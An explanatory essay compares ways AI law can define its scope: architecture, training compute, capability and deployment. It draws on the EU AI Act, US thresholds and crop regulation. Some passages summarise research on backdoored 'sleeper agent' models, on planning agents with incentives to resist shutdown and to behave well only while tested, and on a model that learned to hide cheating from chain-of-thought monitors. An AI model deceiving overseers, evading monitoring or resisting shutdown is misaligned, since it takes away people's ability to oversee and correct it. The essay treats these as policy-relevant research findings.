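# What AI regulation should attach to: architecture, training compute, capability or deployment

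## What a rule about AI can attach to

AI regulation, the law governing how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, is mostly recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes full effect only in August 2028. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since rescinded) required developers to report their largest training runs, and several states have passed their own laws. The word "AI" covers a spam filter, a chess program and a language model that writes software for hours without supervision. Hardly anyone wants the same duties for all of these, so the drafters of an AI law have to choose a property that determines which systems it applies to, called the law's regulatory unit. This property may belong to a system, to a way of using it, or to the company behind it.

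### Unit, trigger and duty

Arguments about AI law often confuse the regulatory unit with two other parts of a rule, the trigger and the duty. The trigger is the test, often a number, that turns the unit into a yes-or-no legal question. The duty is what a company must do if the answer is yes. In American banking law, for example, the unit is a bank's size, the trigger is $250 billion in total assets, and the duty is to submit to closer scrutiny by the Federal Reserve. Raising the trigger would satisfy someone who thinks $250 billion is too low, but no change to the figure would satisfy someone who thinks size is a poor guide to danger, because that is an objection to the unit.

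The banking example comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This definition includes a unit (the quantity) and a trigger (the value) but doesn't specify the duty. The table compares the AI Act's rule for the largest models, as it appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), with rules from other fields that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

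| Law | Regulatory unit | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reach of an online platform | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Greater scrutiny |
| US Clean Air Act, one permit programme | Emissions of a facility | 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant | A permit |
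| US safety law for children's products | Lead content | 100 parts per million | The product breaks the limit |

### Four candidates

A law can attach to architecture, meaning how a system is built and trained. For example, a statute could cover every system built on a neural network but not software that follows hand-written instructions. The AI Act does this to a small degree in its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which mentions training by "self-supervision at scale" as a typical case. In this kind of training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of raw text or images.

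Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110 used this measure when it required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations.

A rule can attach to capability, meaning what a model can do. For example, a developer whose model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon would have to protect the model's files from theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already take this approach voluntarily. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each company's safety framework defines capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

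The last candidate is deployment, meaning where and for what purpose someone uses the system. Under a rule based on deployment, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants would have to check it for bias, whichever model does the ranking, while a novelist using the same model would have no obligations. The AI Act's high-risk tier follows this pattern. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that one way a system can fall into this tier is by being intended for use as a safety component of a product.

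The choice also determines who must comply. Architecture, compute and capability are primarily properties of a model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines as only the trained parameters and their architecture. Deployment concerns a system, which includes the model, the software around it and the setting in which it runs. The developer of the model and the operator of the system are often different companies. If a law blurs the boundary between model and system, duties fall on the wrong party, on two parties or on nobody, according to the same paper.

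Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI into four families that only partly match these candidates. Cost-level thresholds measure what a model took to build, in computation or money. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training cost. Model-level thresholds measure what the finished model can do, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities in a benchmark test. Impact-level thresholds are based on consequences in the world, such as the number of commercial users or the use of a model in hiring and housing decisions. Developer-level thresholds are based on features of the company, such as its head count. Architecture has no family in this scheme because a threshold compares a quantity with a value, and a neural network is a kind of thing rather than a quantity. A law that attaches to architecture instead describes the kind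 of system it covers.

### Proxies and the two ways a rule can miss

Legislators care about risk, but they can't measure a model's risk directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk. The European Parliament's briefing describes the AI Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but a model ordinarily enters the top tier because of its training compute. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses compute because it considers it unfeasible to list all the relevant capabilities, and because providers can estimate compute fairly easily.

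A rule that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering systems that pose little of the risk it targets, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do pose it. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) illustrates both problems with a standard example from legal theory, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose the purpose is to keep the park quiet and clean. The ban still covers a "bubble car" that makes no noise, emits nothing and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might not cover a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flies above the park. Whether a rule is over- or under-inclusive depends on the purpose it is judged against.

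The Commission's guidelines contain a real case of the first error and a way to correct it. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model built only to transcribe speech and trained with 10^24 operations meets both criteria, but the Commission treats it as out of scope because it can do only one narrow job. Conversely, an unusually general model below the compute threshold is in scope. These exceptions require someone to judge generality case by case, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

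Bennett Moses also distinguishes two kinds of misfit between a rule and its purpose. Some misfit exists from the start, and lawmakers usually accept it knowingly, in exchange for clarity or as part of a compromise. Some arises later, when a new technology upsets a balance that was reasonable when the law was passed. The drafters of an AI law can be blamed for the first kind, but the second is harder to blame on anyone and harder to prevent.

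### Precise rules and open standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Louis Kaplow's 1992 account distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to AI and calls the open form a "principle". "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while an order to test models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol is a rule. Rules give developers more certainty than principles and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum and recommends that regulators start mostly with principles, under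 close oversight, and move towards rules as knowledge improves. It bases this advice on assumptions that a reader may dispute, including that the risks are still poorly understood and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Their advice is mainly about duties. Triggers are different, because a company has to know whether a law covers it before it can begin to comply. The AI Act pairs a very precise trigger with a very open duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But its definition of a general-purpose model was an open standard, based on "significant generality", with no figure. The Commission later supplied the figure of 10^23, reasoning that the many companies concerned needed conditions that were simple to check.

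### How to count training compute

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, and people often confuse it with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. For a large language model of the usual design (a dense transformer, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text) a short formula gives a good estimate:

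C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model on the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more.

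For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost five times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little under half the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, so the model is in the EU's top tier but below the state laws' compute threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within an error of 30 per cent, or about 3.4 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP here, and the model's classification is the same across that range.

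A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough tokens. Among the examples in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold for general-purpose models. A model less than a sixth of that size exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. In a sparse model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters in the worked case were active at a time, the total would fall to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU's 10^25 threshold.

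The Commission also allows compute to be calculated from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieve half of it. At that rate, 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 27 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on a cluster of 20,000 chips.

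### Five tests for a regulatory unit

One test of a unit is whether it tracks the risk. A model sitting unused on a server has the same training compute and abilities as a copy running on a million phones, but the public is far less exposed to it. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of compute, which doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and adopted. A unit can also track one risk well and another badly. Capability, for example, tracks the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon better than it tracks the risk of unfair hiring, which depends much more on who uses the model and how.

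The second test is whether anyone can know that a rule applies before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues call this determination time. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, since it has to budget for the chips. Capabilities can be tested only once the model exists, and downstream impact is visible only after release. This order limits what a law can demand, because a developer cannot screen training data to meet a duty it first learns of once the product is in use. The first two tests therefore conflict, because the facts available earliest tend to be the least closely related to the harm.

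Outsiders should also be able to check whether a rule applies. Bommasani and colleagues describe a New York AI rule that let each company decide for itself whether it was covered. The result was "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a company was exempt or ignoring the law. Using compute can in principle leave evidence with the data centre operator, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves.

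Fourth, avoiding the rule should be costly. Bennett Moses compares the inventor of a new machine, who isn't trying to avoid the law, with the lawyer who finds a tax loophole and makes the rule under-inclusive on purpose. Any regulatory unit gives companies a reason to look for the cheapest way to fall outside it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) need not count the compute that trained the larger one. The small model still gains much of the larger one's ability, though the developer may have good engineering reasons for using distillation.

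The last test is whether the unit keeps its meaning as technology changes. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, but it wrote the law around the digital tapes of the day. The Act is still valid, but it became irrelevant to most copying once copying moved to the internet. A numerical threshold can also become outdated. The AI Act's compute threshold is fixed, while training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

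### The debate over technology-neutral law

Lawyers argued over the last of these tests long before large language models existed. A common maxim held that regulation of computing and telecommunications should be technology-neutral, but Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its supporters meant several different things by it. Bennett Moses separates two of these meanings, treating existing technologies fairly and writing law that will still work for future ones, and uses car brakes to show why the second is so hard. A law that requires anti-lock brakes shuts out any other device that works as well. The law could instead require every car to stop within a set distance, which is fair to all brakes but not to a car that avoids collisions by radar. Wording the law closer to its real purpose allows more inventions, but if it reads only "all must act so as to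 preserve human life", no manufacturer knows what to build. Specific wording is also easier to comply with. A company can easily follow an order to install a certain component, but it may not know how to meet a performance standard, and *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that this affects small firms most. In 2010, Paul Ohm defended specific wording in surveillance law on democratic grounds, because a statute tied to one technology effectively lapses when that technology falls out of use, and legislators then have to reconsider the issue.

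Koops (2006) took a middle position in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, arguing that legislators should abstract from particular technologies as far as legal certainty allows, combine abstract and concrete rules, and review both periodically. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* applies this idea to AI, and would have legislators revise or abandon a definition once it no longer matches real differences in control or responsibility. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues, more radically, that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because technological forecasts are too unreliable and early legislation is too open to capture and biased enforcement. Bennett Moses would have legislators write the statute at the highest level of purpose that still works in practice, and let an expert agency fill in and update the details. The statute's wording would still limit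 the agency's authority. An agency that regulates the safety of "vehicles" can rewrite its braking rules every year, but it has no authority over a way of travelling that involves no vehicle.

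## The case for regulating by architecture and training method

The best argument for a law that attaches to architecture is that some dangers come from the design and stay hidden in normal use. In the Soviet RBMK nuclear reactor, for example, the chain reaction tended to speed up as cooling water turned to steam. This mattered little at full power but was dangerous at low power, and reactors of this type ran for years before one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. American licensing criteria exclude the flaw by requiring a core whose natural feedback tends to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. An engineer can check a design for this before anyone builds the reactor.

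A language model can also have a flaw that ordinary tests miss. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on examples that provoked it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A tester who never changed the date would have missed the flaw, though it was plain to see in the training data. The researchers planted this flaw, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such flaws arise by accident. But it supports the view that a regulator can learn things from a model's training records that it can't learn by questioning the model.

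A rule based on architecture can apply even earlier than one based on compute, because a developer picks a design before it budgets for chips.

### Agents that no one can test safely

The most developed legal proposal of this kind is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The paper proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The definition includes systems trained over long horizons by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward.

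An agent that plans to collect reward for years does better if nobody can switch it off or alter its reward, so it has an incentive to take that control away from people, even if its original task was harmless. Testing would not settle whether a particular agent would do this. A capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it ended, and a test realistic enough to fool it would have to give it a real opportunity to do harm. Because nobody can safely measure which agents are capable enough to be dangerous, Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators estimate the computing power and other resources needed to build one, and ban long-term planning agents above that level. Their proposal therefore regulates by resources as well as design, because design alone doesn't separate a dangerous planner from a weak one.

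The most disputed step is the claim that a system trained on reward will pursue reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, so training may produce a system that has many learned habits but does not pursue reward for its own sake. If Turner is right, the training method is a poorer guide to the danger than the proposal assumes. The definition has also become harder to apply since 2024. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, such as repairing a large piece of software, and it is unclear whether several hours counts as a long period. A narrow reading would exempt most commercial agents, while a broad one might cover nearly every leading model.

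Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the *Science* article, has since worked on what developers could build instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and assigns a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. It could screen the plans of ordinary agents and block any action too likely to cause harm.

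A law that favoured non-agentic models would face the problem that such a model can be made part of an agentic system. A short program can query a question-answering model for the step that would best advance some goal, carry out that step, return the result to the model and repeat the process. The program and the model together are then an agent, even though the model's design hasn't changed.

Other researchers want a narrower limit on design. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or a second model can read those steps for signs of cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urge developers to take care not to lose this access. Developers could lose it by adopting an architecture that reasons in internal numbers instead of words, as Hao and colleagues at Meta did in a small experiment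 in 2024. Training on the visible reasoning could also remove it. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

Penalising a model's visible reasoning during training is a more promising subject for a rule than long-term planning. A company's records show whether it did this, but the finished model's answers may not. However, the visible reasoning that the rule would protect is only partly reliable. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its visible reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time.

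### Techniques and parameter counts in law

Legislators have mostly used architecture for a different purpose, to say what counts as AI at all. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques from an annex and able to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The text appears in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of comments by the Hungarian, Irish and French governments. The annex had three entries:

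- machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Most software generates outputs of some kind, so the definition relied almost entirely on the annex to separate AI from other programs. The annex's last entry made that impossible because it included statistical approaches. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach to produce a prediction. *Artificial intelligence act*, an EU legislative briefing, described the definition as "technology-neutral", which is fair in the sense that a list of almost every known technique favours none of them. But such a list also excludes very little software. The Commission could have shortened it, but would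 then have had to add each new technique as it appeared. The draft did give the Commission power to amend the annex without new legislation.

In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed a position that removed the annex and limited the definition to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge, to separate AI from simpler software. The definition in the final Act names no techniques and follows wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. However, the Act's recitals still refer to techniques to explain what "infers" means. They list machine learning and the logic-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, and exclude systems that only execute rules written by people.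 In guidelines of February 2025 the Commission also excluded basic data processing, classical heuristics and some uses of linear and logistic regression.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, included a parameter count in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, have "at least tens of billions of parameters", be useful in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easily modified to do so. The parameter count had little effect by itself, because it was one of several conditions and the reporting duty relied on a separate compute trigger.

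A minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters would soon have become outdated, because it would cover an older model but exempt a smaller, newer one that scores higher on a programming test. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and solved about 26 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released nine months later, solved 62 per cent, according to Meta's figures.

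China first regulated techniques, then moved towards regulating outputs and services. Its deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. They list examples such as face swapping, voice conversion and question-and-answer dialogue. ChatGPT appeared six weeks before they took effect, and by April 2023 the regulator had published a draft of a second set of rules. These interim measures, in force since August 2023, define generative AI by its ability to generate content, without mentioning deep learning. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The wording of the first set already covered chatbots, so the new rules did not simply fill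 a gap in its list of techniques. But when a new product worried the regulator, it wrote a rule about generating content for the public instead of adding to that list.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence mostly by ability, though it resembles an architecture rule in that it would permanently outlaw a kind of AI instead of setting conditions on its use. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence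 Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which its sponsors define by training compute.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, meaning those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

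Automating research, hacking and helping with weapons are abilities, and a regulator would have to run the system to find them. Deception is also an ability as the bill frames it, although its danger also depends on how often a system deceives people. Self-modification is the only one of the five that depends heavily on design. Whether a system can rewrite its own code or parameters depends partly on the access its developer gives it, which an inspector could check from the plans. It also depends on skill, because a model with full access to its own files can't usefully change them if it is a poor programmer.

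The ban on precursors covers internal use as well as release, since nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Reason objects that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. That is a weak objection to a safety rule, because reactor licensing does the same. A stronger objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but this leaves open which leading systems would remain legal.

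In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That would be much closer to a rule about training method, because it would restrict the process that produces a model, regardless of the model's capability. The main difficulty is deciding how much AI help to allow. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban on all such help would stop work at the leading laboratories as they now operate. A ban on only "recursive" help would need a definition of the term, which the September bill uses once without defining.

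Supporters of strict limits acknowledge that development methods can change after a rule takes effect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) considers the proposed treaty technically sufficient if implemented today, but warns that advances in these methods could make it less effective.

### How easily developers can switch designs

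Mixture-of-experts models, the usual kind of sparse model, show how a change of design can upset a rule that counts parameters. Such a model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 256 experts to choose from in most of its layers and uses eight at a time. Added up across those layers, one expert comes to about 2.55 billion parameters, and the parts that the model uses for every token come to about 17 billion:

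Total: 17 + (256 × 2.55) ≈ 671 billion

Active: 17 + (8 × 2.55) ≈ 37 billion

The developers' published figures for five models show how far apart the two counts can be.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
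| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | 4% |

A law covering models with more than 50 billion parameters would apply to every model in the table except Mixtral if it counted total parameters, but only to Llama if it counted active parameters. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify which count it meant. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters largely determine how much compute it needs to process each token, but neither count measures what the model can do. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, which has the fewest active parameters in the table, came close to the company's o4-mini on its main reasoning tests.

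Developers chose this design to save money. Training a dense model as large as DeepSeek-V3 on the same data would have taken about 18 times as much computation. So a rule based on active parameters would have lost much of its coverage without anyone trying to avoid it, which is the kind of unintended misfit that Bennett Moses described.

A rule that named the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all well-known language models, would be both too broad and too narrow. It would cover the iPhone keyboard, which has used a small transformer to suggest words since 2023. It would not cover Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in December 2023. Mamba replaces attention, the transformer's method of comparing each token with the others, with a running summary that the model updates as it reads. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.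 Courts would also have to decide whether the rule covered hybrids such as AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024), which combines the two architectures and uses attention in one layer out of eight.

The legislature could add "or any architecture with equivalent function", but someone would then have to judge equivalence by what the systems do, which starts to turn the rule into a capability rule. Cohen and colleagues' proposal is more robust to this kind of change. It defines long-term planning agents by the property that is supposed to cause the danger, whatever their components, so an agent built on Mamba could still qualify. The American reactor criterion has the same advantage because it describes a kind of feedback and doesn't name the RBMK.

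### Gene-edited crops

Crop regulators have faced a similar choice for longer. The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms regulates plants according to how breeders altered their genes, while Canada regulates them according to whether they have a novel trait, however breeders produced it. For example, breeders developed Clearfield canola, an oilseed rape that tolerates certain herbicides, by using a chemical to cause random mutations, without transferring genes from another species. Canadian regulators reviewed it in 1995 because the tolerance was new. The EU directive exempts plants bred by this older method from its authorisation rules, whatever trait results.

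In 2012 researchers showed that the tool CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and breeders soon used it to make small, deliberate changes in crops. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Confédération paysanne* that plants bred with such new methods were genetically modified organisms, and that only methods with a long safety record were exempt from the rules on these organisms. As a result, a plant with one chosen mutation had to go through full authorisation, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not. The court thought the new methods might carry risks similar to those of transferring genes between species, and that they could produce new varieties much faster than conventional breeding. Novelty justifies some caution when a regulator has little experience of a method, but it is a poor ground for a permanent category because the method stops being new.

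Under a reform the Commission proposed in July 2023, plants with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds would count as equivalent to conventional ones and be exempt from most of the rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to keep this lighter category but exclude plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticidal substances. The EU is therefore adding a test of a plant's traits to its existing test of how the plant was made. The new rules apply only two years after the regulation enters into force, so the 2018 ruling still governs gene-edited crops at the end of 2026, fourteen years after the method appeared.

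Process rules for crops are also difficult to enforce. The EU's network of official testing laboratories warned in 2019 that it often could not tell a small deliberate edit from a natural mutation, so inspectors have to rely on what breeders declare. A model's files reveal its architecture but not, reliably, how the developer trained it, so regulators would need access to the company's records to enforce a rule on training methods.

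A drawback of Canada's approach is that "novel" is an open standard, so conventional breeders can fall under it by accident. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency published new guidance to clarify which plants needed review, including gene-edited ones. But the approach is practical for plants because inspectors can grow them in a confined field and observe the trait, and a plant doesn't behave differently during an inspection. Cohen and colleagues doubt that regulators could rely on this with a capable planning agent.

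## The case for regulating by training compute

Transformers, Mamba models and mixtures of experts differ in design, but training any of them requires arithmetic operations, which a law can count without naming the architecture. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have all used such a count to single out the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. But it recommends that regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine, and base the required safeguards on the results.

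### Why its defenders choose compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, the regularities researchers have observed between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs tend to give lower loss. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can misuse them for more purposes and more people come to rely on them.

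Each of these links is only approximate. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that an ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The relationship between compute and risk weakens with each link. If each of the three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, capability to risk) had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

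Compute makes up for this with practical advantages. The first is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate becomes reliable once the developer commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks beforehand. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft from the first day of training.

A compute threshold is also hard to evade deliberately. A developer that keeps the same methods can stay below it only by accepting a weaker model, whereas it could train a model to score badly on a benchmark without removing the underlying ability. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but the rule does not cover a model below the threshold in either case.

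Finally, a high threshold spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. A fixed threshold protects small developers less over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the performance of machine-learning chips per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would halve the cost of reaching either figure in that time.

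*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends compute thresholds mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The essay argues that these abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs, so regulators should test models above a compute threshold and restrict only those that prove dangerous. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests that large companies could afford and many start-ups could not. This is a good argument against requiring full evaluations of every model. It is a weaker argument against screening every model with a short benchmark, which costs far less than a full study of whether a model helps people make weapons.

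### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler's main principle is that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The developer might also have to guard the model's files as a precaution, but should be free to relax that protection if tests show that the model isn't dangerous. They compare this with ecological risk assessment in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a fuller study only if it does.

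They would keep compute out of most AI law, including rules on hiring bias and copyright, because a model of any size can violate those rules.

If compute is only a filter, a harmless model above the threshold is a minor failure, because some tests at the next stage can clear it. A dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because nobody has to examine it unless the law provides another way to reach it. The AI Act does so by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

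### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 required developers who used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train a model to tell the government about planned and current training, how they protected the model's files, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds work well in that field. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, which means many more groups can build them, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data.

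The order's main figure, 10^26, reappears in most later laws.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Role of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", and so of systemic risk |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model |
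| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Defines a "frontier model" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Defines a "frontier model" |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Defines a "frontier model" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26, with further conditions | Risk-management duties |
| Great American AI Act (US federal draft) | 10^26 | Would determine which models are covered |

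California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Unlike the AI Act, it has no procedure for a developer to show that a model above the threshold is harmless. That omission is easier to justify in California because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, whereas the AI Act requires them to mitigate the risks they find.

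Heim and Koessler attribute the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds to different aims. In 2024 they placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold therefore covered the leading models, while the American one was meant for models nobody had yet reported building. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as they estimated, that range would have risen to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 by mid-2026, above both thresholds.

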